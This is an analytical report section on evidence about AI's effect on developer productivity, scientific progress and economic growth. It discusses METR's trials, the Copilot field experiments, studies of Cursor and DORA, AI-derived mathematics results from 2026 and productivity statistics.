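The developers were wrong about how much AI helped overall, but they could tell which tasks suited it better. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of their time, and the slowdown was largest where they expected the least help. Their forecasts of how long tasks would take also correlated fairly well with the actual times, at about 0.6.

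### The follow-up that METR could not trust

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. In a February update, METR (2026) published the results but warned that they were unreliable.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
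| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the new intervals include zero, so even at face value they do not establish a speed-up. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objects to posts that presented the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity boost, a figure that comes from ten people.

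A bigger problem is that some developers and tasks were missing from the study. More developers now refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20.

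A hypothetical developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each with or without AI, and the other two take 20 hours each by hand but two with AI. AI would cut the total from 56 hours to 20. If the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, even a perfectly run trial on the remaining eight will find no effect.

This kind of selection should make AI look less useful than it is, if the people and tasks missing from the trial were ones AI would have helped. The first trial showed that developers can expect a saving and not get one, but also that they could pick out the tasks that suited AI better. The follow-up data show the same pattern. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed those data and found an overall speed-up of 6%, with 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on the rest.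 TFD then made a rough calculation that assumed half the tasks and developers were missing and that AI would have helped them unusually much. This gave a speed-up of about 20%, which TFD offers as an illustration of how large the bias could be.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks on which they could not use AI, and one finished none of them. If developers abandon the hardest of these tasks, the ones they complete make work without AI look faster than it is, which again hides some of the benefit of AI.

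Agents also made it hard to measure how long a task took. A developer might give an agent a job, work on something else for 40 minutes and then spend five minutes checking the result. That task took either five minutes or 45, depending on what counts as working on it. Timing tasks one by one misses much of the benefit of running several agents at once, which Denicola considered the most promising way to use them.

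METR judged it likely that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before. It based this mainly on conversations with participants, which are also self-reports, and called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. Still, the estimates moved in that direction, and the main known biases probably make them too low. Developers like these were therefore probably faster with AI by then, but the trial does not establish whether they saved 10% of their time or half of it.

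### Asking people about value instead of speed

With trials getting harder to run, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, mostly engineers, researchers, academics and PhD students. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. One version asked how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI, which is close to what this report calls the labour speed-up.

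The answers differ partly because people take on different work once AI speeds up some tasks. In a separate note, METR (2026) gives an example of an engineer who writes documents and code changes. A document takes an hour, and AI cuts the time for a code change from five hours to one. The engineer needs both, so the note measures the value of the work as the square root of the number of documents times the number of code changes. The engineer then does best by spending half of an eight-hour day on each, which produces 4 documents and 0.8 of a code change without AI, and 4 of each with it.

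The engineer could now produce the old day's output in 4.8 hours, a speed-up of 1.67 times. The new day's output would once have taken 24 hours, a speed-up of 3 times. The value of the day's work has risen 2.24 times. All three figures are correct, but someone asked how long today's work would have taken without AI will answer "three times as long". Tasks that people do only because AI has made them quick, which METR calls "Cadillac tasks", can greatly inflate this answer.

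Asking about value avoids that problem, but people can still misjudge it. Respondents put the gain at 1.3 times for March 2025, during METR's first trial. The trial's developers believed something close to that at the time, a 20% time saving, which means working 1.25 times as fast, but they were actually slower. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who had given at least two answers of ten times or more. It could inspect the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

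The sample is not representative either. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have had unusual views about AI.

### What self-reports can be used for

No simple correction can turn such estimates into measurements. Subtracting 40 percentage points from each one would assume that everyone shares the error of 16 developers in early 2025. The Copilot users erred in the opposite direction. When staff at Anthropic or any other AI company say they work twice as fast, their claim is evidence of how useful they find the tools, but not of how much faster they work.

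Self-reports are more useful for comparisons. Developers in the first trial had some idea of which tasks suited AI, so self-reports can help show where it is useful. Asking the same people the same question each year could reveal a trend if their bias stayed roughly constant, although the bias might grow as tools become more pleasant to use. METR's survey does not yet provide such a trend because respondents gave its figures of 1.3 times for 2025, 2 for 2026 and 2.5 for 2027 in one sitting, recalling the first and forecasting the last.

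Records of what people did with AI can provide a partial check. METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of its staff and estimate how long the work would have taken by hand. Estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to 13, and the person with the largest saving typically ran more than two agents at once. Epoch AI used a similar method on the work of 41 core contributors to OpenAI's Codex, whose code is public. On 8% of contributor-days in the second quarter of 2026, the work would have taken an engineer more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. Both organisations treat these figures as upper limits, because people would have skipped or simplified much of the work without AI.

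METR recommends that AI companies survey managers or productivity researchers rather than the people using the tools, and ask about value instead of speed. The median respondent claimed they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. METR has considered actually taking away some respondents' access for that month in a future survey, so that people would have a reason to name a price they meant.

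## From faster coding to more finished software

Faster coding leads to more finished software, but a team's output rises much less than its coding speed. In the largest field experiments, developers with an early coding assistant completed about 26% more changes to their programs, with a wide margin of error. Teams lose some of the time they save because someone has to review and repair the extra code. Coding agents can do part of that work, but the evidence on teams that rely on them comes mostly from vendors and single cases.

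### Amdahl's law

Developers do much more than write code. They work out what to build, test it, review each other's changes and get approval to release them. Amdahl's law gives the effect on the whole job of speeding up one part:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that becomes faster, and s is how many times faster it becomes. Suppose a new feature takes 100 units of work, 30 of them coding. If AI makes coding five times faster, those 30 units fall to 6 and the total falls to 76, a speedup of about 1.3 times. Making coding even faster adds very little, because the speedup would be only about 1.4 times even if coding took no time at all.

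Agents change the calculation because they can also draft specifications, run tests and review code. The invented figures below divide the other 70 units into stages and compare three ways a team might use AI.

| Stage | No AI | Faster coding | Faster coding, more review | Agents at most stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specifying | 15 | 15 | 15 | 10 |
| Coding | 30 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Testing | 20 | 20 | 20 | 5 |
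| Review | 15 | 15 | 30 | 10 |
| Meetings, approvals, release | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 76 | 91 | 51 |
| Overall speed-up | 1 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 2.0 |

A team that uses agents at most stages works twice as fast, even though coding still takes 6 units. Meetings, approvals and release work make up 39% of the remaining time, which limits the team to five times its original speed however fast the other work gets. But if AI only writes code, and writes so much that review takes twice as long, the team is just 10% faster.

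### Experiments inside three companies

The best evidence on ordinary jobs comes from experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large electronics manufacturer. In 2022 and 2023, when GitHub Copilot was still an autocomplete tool, each company gave it to randomly chosen developers and made the others wait. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined the data on 4,867 developers and found that using Copilot raised the number of tasks completed each week by 26.08%. The standard error is 10.3 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46%.

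A "task" here is a pull request, a proposed set of changes that a colleague usually reviews before it joins the main code. The average Microsoft developer completed fewer than one a week before the experiment, so the gain at Microsoft was about one extra pull request a month.

| Company | Increase in pull requests | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 27.4% | 12.9 | 2% to 53% |
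| Accenture | 17.9% | 18.7 | −19% to 55% |
| Unnamed manufacturer | 54.0% | 42.6 | −30% to 138% |
| Combined | 26.1% | 10.3 | 6% to 46% |

Only the Microsoft result differs clearly from zero on its own. The combined estimate weights results by precision, so the Microsoft result gets about 64% of the weight. Accenture abandoned a second experiment after layoffs affected 42% of the participants. The surviving data suggest a 39% fall in pull requests, with a standard error of 37 points. Including them lowers the combined gain to 21%.

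The estimate was imprecise even with nearly 5,000 developers, partly because their output varied so much from week to week and partly because many ignored the tool. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks. Cui and colleagues therefore used the random offer to estimate Copilot's effect on developers who adopted it because they were offered it. Those developers may benefit more or less than others.

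They also simply compared developers who had started using Copilot with those who had not, and found a gain of only 6%, with a standard error below 2 points. This estimate is more precise than the experimental one but less trustworthy, because developers chose whether and when to start, perhaps during unusually quiet or busy periods. The experiments are good evidence that Copilot increased output, but they don't show whether the gain was closer to 10% or 40%.

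### How long the gain lasts

A developer can complete more changes now but leave code that slows the whole team down later. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. They dated each adoption by when a Cursor settings file appeared and chose 1,380 similar projects without one for comparison. They estimated Cursor's effect as how much more the adopters changed than the comparison projects did over the same months.

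In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, and commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 55%. Both gains had disappeared after two months. The quality problems lasted longer. Over the months after adoption, an automatic code checker gave 30% more warnings on average, and code complexity, a score for how hard the code is to follow, was 42% higher.

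He and colleagues found that projects with more warnings and more complex code went on to add fewer lines. But this can't fully explain why the gain vanished, because they estimate that complexity would have to roughly triple, or warnings rise about fivefold, to cancel out the benefit of Cursor. They think many developers also got excited about Cursor, became frustrated and stopped using it. Projects kept some of the extra speed in months when developers were still updating their Cursor settings. The two-month limit therefore partly reflects how quickly volunteers lose interest in a new tool, which matters less in a company that expects its staff to use one.

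Bigger programs produce more warnings whoever writes them, and after accounting for size, He and colleagues found no significant effect of Cursor on warnings. Complexity was still 9% higher, which suggests that the AI wrote more convoluted code than people would have. Half the projects had three contributors or fewer, and Cursor only made its agent the default in February 2025, so the results may not apply to large teams using the agents of 2026.

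Earlier research on whole projects found positive but modest effects. He and colleagues cite an analysis of Copilot usage data that estimated a 6.5% increase in accepted pull requests per project. Another study compared Python packages with R packages and found that Python packages had 17.8% more new releases after Copilot became available. A release is closer to finished software than a pull request, but the researchers did not know which packages' developers had used Copilot.

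### What developers and their employers report

DORA, a research group at Google, surveys technology workers every year about how well their teams deliver software. Its throughput measure combines how quickly changes reach users, how often a team releases them and how fast the team recovers from a failed release. Its instability measure combines the share of releases that need immediate repair with the share that are unplanned fixes for earlier problems.

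In 2024, DORA estimated that each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% higher instability. A year later, DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), based on nearly 5,000 responses, found that people who had adopted AI more fully reported higher throughput, though they still reported more instability. RedMonk (2025) notes that AI use had also become associated with more time spent on valuable work, another reversal from 2024. Teams may have learned to use the tools, or the tools may have improved.

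These are correlations between answers each person gave in a single survey. The adoption score includes how much people trust AI output as well as how often they use it, so someone whose team already works smoothly may score higher because AI gives them less trouble. The survey also provides little evidence about agents, since 61% of respondents had never used AI in agent mode.

DORA interprets its findings to mean that AI amplifies an organisation's existing strengths and weaknesses. In the report's foreword, Gene Kim gives the example of Adidas, where teams that could test and release their work independently gained 20% to 30% in a trial of AI tools. Teams whose software depended closely on the company's central business system gained little or nothing. Amdahl's law would predict this difference, because the second group spends more of its time on slow testing and release, which the AI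 tools did not speed up.

Time savings look small in a survey of developers at the bank BNY Mellon. *Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,989 responses. It found that 86% of respondents were satisfied or very satisfied with GitHub Copilot, but about 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week, or under 2.5% of a 40-hour week. Satisfaction and time saved were only weakly correlated (r = 0.34). Nearly 400 people were very satisfied even though they reported saving no more than about half an hour, so a popular tool may not be saving much time. However, the highest answer available was "2+ hours", so someone who saved twenty hours would have given the same answer as someone who saved two.

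Developers elsewhere report far larger savings. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes a survey by the software company Atlassian in which 26% said AI saved them ten or more hours a week, down from 68% a year earlier. Only 28% noticed less friction in their work than before AI. The tools improved during that year, so the fall probably has another cause, such as a different mix of respondents or more time spent correcting AI output. People who now use AI for everything may also struggle to remember how long the work used to take.

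### Why counts of output mislead

Lines of code are easy to count, but more lines do not mean a better program. A developer who replaces 500 confusing lines with 50 clear ones has improved the software and reduced the count. AI makes line counts less reliable because it can produce long-winded code with almost no effort. In the Cursor study, the number of lines written at least tripled in the first month, while the number of commits rose by only about half.

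Pull requests are a somewhat better measure, because a colleague usually has to approve them. Cui and colleagues chose them assuming that each company has a fairly stable idea of how much work goes into one. That may have been true with autocomplete, but AI can lead people to split the same work into more pieces. Faros AI sells tools for measuring developers' work, and its *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* cites data from its customers, in which developers using AI completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests. That is about 64% more pull requests per task. Faros AI found no improvement in delivery for the companies as a whole.

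Raw counts also rise when more people join a project. *Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (Li, Ye and Olowoniyi, 2026) tracked vLLM, an open-source program for running language models. Its merged pull requests rose 21-fold, from 38 a month in 2023 to an average of 797 a month between January 2025 and June 2026. But the number of contributors was also growing, by about ten a month. In the later period an average of 274 people contributed each month, which works out to fewer than three merged pull requests each. Rising demand for language models probably also helped the project grow, and the study had no comparison group to separate the effect of AI tools from these other causes.

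The share of code written by AI is the weakest of these measures because it doesn't depend on how much software is produced. If a team used to write 1,000 lines a week by hand and now writes 250 while AI writes the other 750, the AI share has risen from zero to 75% with no change in output. Encore's *State of AI Native Delivery 2026* (2026) collects Google's statements about its own code, in which the AI share rose from about 25% in late 2024 to 75% of new code in 2026. Those figures show that Google's engineers now rely heavily on AI, but not that Google builds three times as much software. Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code is more informative because it measures an amount, but it has the same problem as any count of lines.

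Managers can make all of these measures less reliable by rewarding employees for improving them. An employee whose bonus depends on pull requests can easily ask an agent for more of them. Viktor Farcic overstates the problem when he argues, in the DevOps Paradox podcast episode *DOP 365* (2026), that developers and their employers now game every technical metric.

Researchers have not agreed on a better measure. Wittig and Mailach counted 187 measures in just 45 studies, and even "task completion time" has several meanings. Some researchers timed people, while others asked them whether they agreed that AI made them faster. Someone who disagreed might mean that AI made no difference or that it slowed them down.

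Wittig and Mailach found that 71% of results based on people's perceptions favoured AI, compared with 55% of results based on objective measurements. Negative results made up 7% of the perception-based results and 14% of the objective ones. These percentages count each result equally, regardless of the size of the effect or the quality of the study, and some studies contributed several results. Still, the pattern fits METR's slowdown trial, in which developers overestimated the benefit of AI.

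### Review, defects and maintenance

As AI writes more of the code, developers spend more time directing the AI and checking its output. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed professional engineers in October 2024 and again six months later, with 95 people answering both times. In all, 82% of participants said they spent less time writing code. Vella and Blincoe use the term "supervisory engineering" for work that includes telling the AI what to do, evaluating the result and correcting it. Participants consistently felt more productive, but their concentration suffered and the work became more mentally demanding. All of them already used AI assistants, so the survey left out anyone who had tried one and given up.

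Extra review can completely cancel out faster coding. Suppose a team can review 50 changes a week, and AI raises the number its developers submit from 50 to 60. The team still finishes 50 a week, and the queue grows by ten each week. Developers submit 20% more changes, but users see no difference. To finish more, the team has to review faster, review less carefully or let AI do some of the reviewing. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey by the software company JetBrains in which teams reported this kind of pressure.

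Measurements of review time are less consistent. Among the studies that Wittig and Mailach examined, one found that AI significantly lengthened the time until approval, one found that AI significantly shortened it, and one found no significant change. AI-written changes might be harder to check, but AI can also catch simple mistakes before a colleague sees them.

The evidence on defects is mixed too. At Microsoft, Cui and colleagues found that the share of reviewers who approved a pull request rose by about 10% with Copilot, and they saw no sign of worse code. At Accenture, the share of successful builds, meaning attempts to turn the code into a working program, fell by 17%. Developers there were also building much more often, so some failures may have been quick experiments they never meant to keep. Wittig and Mailach classified only three of 16 results on code quality as negative, including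 reports of more bugs. An analysis cited by He and colleagues found that project maintainers accepted 83.8% of 567 pull requests written with Claude Code.

Code that satisfies a reviewer may still be hard to change two years later, and few agents have been in use long enough for anyone to know how much trouble their code will cause. DORA's findings on instability and the rise in complexity after Cursor adoption are reasons to expect some extra maintenance. Better agents could reduce that work by tidying up old code, which developers often put off doing.

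Maintenance probably matters less for AI research than for a bank or an online shop, because researchers often write code for a single experiment and then discard it. But a bug in that code can produce a false result, and checking for bugs still takes time.

### Teams that rely on agents

Data from 2026 suggest that teams have fixed some of the early problems with agents but are not yet releasing software much faster. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) draws on more than 22 million automated runs that build and test software, all from August 2026. The data come from CircleCI, which sells the service that performs these runs. At the start of the year, AI-generated code was overwhelming many teams with oversized changes and failed builds. By August, success rates on the main version of their code had recovered from a five-year low, and teams were repairing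 failures sooner.

Most of these teams were still not delivering faster. Daily activity on unfinished changes had risen by 40% since the first quarter, which suggests that agents had made it easier to start work than to finish it. CircleCI sells testing, so it benefits when customers worry about broken code. Its finding that build success recovered goes against that interest, which makes the finding more believable.

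InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the number of changes merged into Spotify's main code each month more than doubled as developers used AI. Spotify then had to review how it controls quality and reliability, and changed its testing, its monitoring and its ability to undo faulty releases. A rise in merged changes is stronger evidence of extra output than a rise in code waiting for review, but it doesn't measure improvements that listeners would notice.

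*One Developer Is All You Need* gives the most detailed example of a project built around agents. The Brazilian bank Itaú had planned for four people to build a digital signature service in six three-week periods. One engineer built it in three periods, with an eighth of the planned labour, using four AI agents to draft requirements and specifications, write code and create tests. The engineer accepted 90% of the AI-written code without major changes, and the bank found one defect after validation and none after release.

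The paper compares the results with a plan, which may have been generous, and the engineer who did the work also collected the data. The engineer had more than eight years' experience, four of them with the bank's systems, and could spot mistakes that a newcomer would have missed. The paper calls its figures a lower bound because the agents available in August and September 2025 were worse than later ones at planning changes across several codebases. A lower bound is reasonable for the same engineer on the same project, but a typical team could easily do worse.

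Even in this favourable case, agents reduced labour far more than waiting time. Each piece of work still took 15 to 20 days to get through the bank's process, and that time did not fall as the engineer's output rose. Testing windows, accessibility approvals and handovers to other teams caused most of the delay, so faster agents would have done little to shorten it.

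## Whether science, new products and the economy have sped up

AI has clearly sped up mathematics and theoretical computer science, where models solved problems in the autumn of 2026 that had been open for decades. There is much less evidence of faster progress in laboratory science. New apps are appearing faster, but US productivity is growing at an ordinary pace. The second premise therefore holds for some kinds of output but remains unproven for most of the economy.

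### Mathematics and algorithms

OpenAI began training a new internal model on August 28, 2026. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, published 24 days later, reported that the model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other long-standing problems. On October 6 the company released 372 results. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread out.

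Two of OpenAI's results concern algorithms that computers use constantly. The first is the fast Fourier transform, which programmers have used since 1965 to split a signal, such as a sound recording, into its frequencies. It takes about N log N operations for N samples, and nobody knew whether the log N factor was necessary. In October the model found a method that needed very slightly fewer operations, and on November 24 OpenAI published a proof that the minimum is about N√(log N).

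Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that the proof counts operations in a standard theoretical model, where each step combines two available numbers into a weighted sum. The proof shows that an algorithm with about this many steps exists and that no algorithm can use substantially fewer. The second result may matter more to theorists, who had been trying since the 1970s to prove, without special restrictions, that at least one specific calculation of this type needs more than a fixed multiple of N steps.

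In practice the result changes very little. With a million samples, log N is about 20 and its square root is roughly 4.5, so the speedup is at most a factor of four or five. Real programs would speed up less, if at all, because they spend much of their time moving data in memory, which the theoretical model ignores. The applied mathematician John Cook (2026) wrote in *Faster Fourier Transform* that even the October algorithm is faster only in a "VERY theoretical sense".

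The other result is an algorithm, found by the model, that multiplies two n-digit binary numbers in about n(log n)^(1−ε) steps, where ε is 2^−182. The previous record was n log n, and for numbers a billion digits long the new algorithm reduces the step count by less than one part in 10^54. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (2026), David Harvey, who helped to set that record, still considers the result an enormous advance. Theorists judge such algorithms by what happens as n grows without limit, and by that standard the improvement is far larger than those of the previous 50 years. Harvey also notes that experts widely believed n log n to be the best possible.

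Three days after the October release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results. They included a method for multiplying n-by-n matrices in about n^2.25 steps, and in November OpenAI proved that no method can have a smaller exponent. Language models do most of their computing by multiplying matrices, so a practical version would directly help AI development. But algorithms like this are usually faster than ordinary ones only for matrices far too large for any computer.

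Aaronson expects practical uses to follow once mathematicians understand the new ideas, which could take years. After two weeks of hard work, Harvey understood only a small fraction of the multiplication paper, while Claude seemed to grasp all of it in minutes. Software teams have a similar problem when agents write code faster than people can review it. Slow human understanding matters less if AI systems can apply the results themselves.

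Mathematics has still sped up. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that the week of these November results felt like the start of an AI singularity, and hoped that it would affect only "hard math problems".

### Why checkable fields moved first

A computer can check a mathematical proof if someone writes it in a formal language such as Lean. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17.4 million lines of Lean, far more than any person could read carefully. Checking can also take little computing power. Within a day of the November Fourier result, a blogger had rebuilt its Lean proof in about four hours on an Apple M1 Max machine. Maier reports that the blogger also tried a deliberately false version of the theorem, and the checker rejected it.

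Checking AI results in Lean appears to work. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, noted that several AI results without a Lean proof had been retracted, but none with one had needed to be.

Automatic checking also makes proofs easier to find. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) explains that mathematicians can split a problem into small pieces, solve them separately and reassemble them, confident that every piece is correct. AI developers can use the same checks to train a model, by letting it attempt thousands of problems and rewarding the answers that pass. Automatic checks are weaker in programming, because tests catch many mistakes but rarely prove that a program does what its users want.

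Mathematics also had a long list of precisely stated, unsolved problems. In *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, the astrophysicist Adam Frank (2026) points out that people gave the AI both the problems and the history of earlier work on them. Scientists often have to work out which question to ask and then answer it by observing the world. AI research resembles mathematics in some ways and empirical science in others. A computer can score a new model automatically, but someone has to decide which experiment to run and how to interpret the score.

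### Laboratory and clinical science

Drug development shows how physical experiments can limit the benefit of faster thinking. AI can propose a molecule in hours, but researchers still have to make it, test it in patients and wait for the results. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* collects the US Food and Drug Administration's figures for each stage of human trials.

| Stage | People | Usual length | Share of drugs that move on |
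|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1: safety and dose | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% |
| Phase 2: signs that it works | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| Phase 3: large-scale test | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |

Multiplying the last column gives the chance that a drug entering Phase 1 gets through all three phases, which is 6% or 7%.

Suppose a drug takes four years to design and six to test, and AI cuts the design time to four months. The total falls from ten years to a little over six, a speed-up of only 1.6 times, as Amdahl's law predicts. AI could help more by choosing better drugs. If it doubled the share that pass Phase 2, companies would get twice as many successful drugs from the same number of trials, even if every trial took as long as before. But it would take years of trials to find out whether the share had risen because of AI.

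As of October 2026, no drug discovered or designed by AI had full approval in the United States. The closest was zasocitinib, with a decision due in early 2027, but whether it counts is disputed because its developer combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. Primack and Rychlewski (2026) conclude, in the words of their title, that *AI is not yet driving drug development*. In *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, Pearlman (2026) expects the large number of AI-generated candidates to cause a backlog at Phase 2.

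The lack of approvals is weak evidence about current models. Any drug that regulators consider in 2027 entered development years before the models of 2026 existed, so approvals will not show how useful those models were for drug design until the 2030s.

### The materials paper that MIT disowned

For six months, the best evidence that AI speeds up laboratory science seemed to come from a paper whose data MIT has since said cannot be trusted. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a PhD student in economics at MIT, posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* in November 2024. It described a US company that had given an AI tool to more than 1,000 materials researchers, with some teams chosen at random to get it earlier than others. According to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*, the paper claimed that researchers with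 the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations.

These were exactly the measurements the second premise needs, because they came from scientists doing their normal jobs and tracked the gains from discovery to products. Futurism reports that The Wall Street Journal, Nature and The Atlantic all covered the findings. Gizmodo's *MIT Backs Away From Paper Claiming Scientists Make More Discoveries with AI* says the paper had impressed a Nobel laureate in economics and "floored" professors in the field.

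Two of the MIT economists thanked in the paper, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, later became concerned about it and alerted the university. In May 2025, MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) said the university had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". MIT asked for the paper to be withdrawn and said that the author had left. Privacy rules prevented the university from explaining what its review had found. By then other writers had built on the results. Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025), which relied on the paper, now carries an editor's note about it.

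The paper appealed to readers partly because its numbers were plausible. The 44% gain it reported falls between the 26% that Cui and colleagues found for Copilot in ordinary jobs and the 55.8% from the original Copilot experiment. If the paper had claimed a tenfold gain, readers would probably have asked sooner where the data came from. Even people who were cautious about AI believed it, including Acemoglu, who had published one of the lowest estimates of AI's economic benefits only months before.

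Anyone with a decent computer could check the Fourier proof in an afternoon, while the unnamed company's records were closed to outsiders. AI tools may still help materials scientists a great deal, and the discrediting of the paper is not evidence against that. But it does show that a detailed, plausible result is weak evidence when nobody else can see the data. Some of the most important claims about research speed at AI companies also rest on confidential records.

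### New apps, firms and patents

If programmers had become several times more productive, we would expect a surge of new software. The programmer Mike Judge looked for one in his September 2025 essay *Where's the Shovelware?* He checked counts of new mobile apps, computer games, web domains and public code projects, and found nothing unusual, even though coding assistants had been popular for more than two years.

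The surge in apps came later. The analytics company Appfigures counted 60% more new apps in Apple's and Google's app stores in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The timing suggests that agents, which can build an entire simple app for someone who cannot program, mattered more than assistants. These figures count launches, so an app with three users counts as much as one with three million. They are good evidence that software has become easier to make, but they don't show how much more useful software people now have.

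Counts of new companies are harder to interpret. Americans filed about 3.5 million applications to start a business in 2019 and about 5.5 million in 2023, according to the US Census Bureau. Most of the rise came in 2020 and 2021, during the pandemic and before ChatGPT existed. A high number of new firms today is therefore weak evidence of an effect from AI unless it is well above the 2021 level.

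Patent data are not much use yet, because the US patent office normally publishes applications 18 months after filing. Most applications filed in the summer of 2026 will not be public until about the end of 2027. Language models have also made applications easier to write, so a rise in filings could just mean that companies were patenting weaker ideas.

### What workers and companies report

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, found that AI chatbots had almost no average effect on pay or working hours. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including software developers, teachers and journalists, and linked the answers to official records. They then compared how pay and hours changed for people who did and did not take up chatbots. The confidence intervals ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

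Users in the Danish study reported saving about 3% of their working time, or a little over an hour a week. The professionals in Noy and Zhang's experiment spent 40% less time on their writing tasks, but writing of that kind, such as press releases, takes up only part of a working week. The Danish result suggests that either few tasks suited the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, or people rarely used them for the tasks that did.

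Pay and hours are also poor measures of output. A teacher could prepare better lessons in the same 37 hours, for the same salary, and neither number would change. The study is strong evidence that chatbots had not transformed the Danish labour market by 2024, and weaker evidence that they had not raised productivity.

Company executives reported something similar two years later. *Firm Data on AI*, a February 2026 paper by Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percent a year. They were guessing, like the developers in METR's trial, but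 most did not claim large gains.

### Acemoglu's estimate and the national figures

The best-known pessimistic forecast comes from *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, which Acemoglu published in 2024. It predicts that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by no more than about 0.66% over ten years. The calculation multiplies three numbers:

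- AI could affect about 20% of the work in the US economy, measured by its economic value.
- Companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of that work within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of the total.
- On that 4.6%, AI would cut labour costs by 27%. Labour makes up a little over half of all costs, so the overall saving is 14.4%.

Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%. Acemoglu thought that even this was probably too high, because the early experiments used easy tasks.

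The estimate depends heavily on its inputs. The 27% is the average of the savings in Noy and Zhang's writing experiment and the customer support study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. The 23% comes from research on computer vision, a different technology. If AI instead became profitable for half of the affected work and halved its labour costs, the same method would give about 2.7%, four times as much. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied to Acemoglu in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?*, also from 2024. They used the same approach with other published values and got results from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68, roughly ten times Acemoglu's estimate.

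Acemoglu also left out the possibility that AI would transform science, because he thought this unlikely to have large effects within ten years. That was reasonable in 2024, and the mathematical results of 2026 have not yet affected the economy. But the intelligence explosion argument depends on AI speeding up research, so his estimate cannot refute it.

National statistics cannot yet settle the dispute. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of the range for the past two years and close to the average since the Second World War. An economy-wide boom that would double or triple productivity growth has therefore not begun. AI could easily be adding half a percentage point without anyone being able to tell from that figure, because productivity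 growth often changes by more than that from one year to the next, and nobody knows what it would have been without AI.

### Why the gains could arrive late

General-purpose technologies have taken decades to raise productivity before. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, describes how American factories adopted electricity. The first power stations opened in the early 1880s, but the large productivity gains came in the 1920s. Factory owners at first replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor, which saved little. They gained far more after they gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines around the flow of work, often in a new factory.

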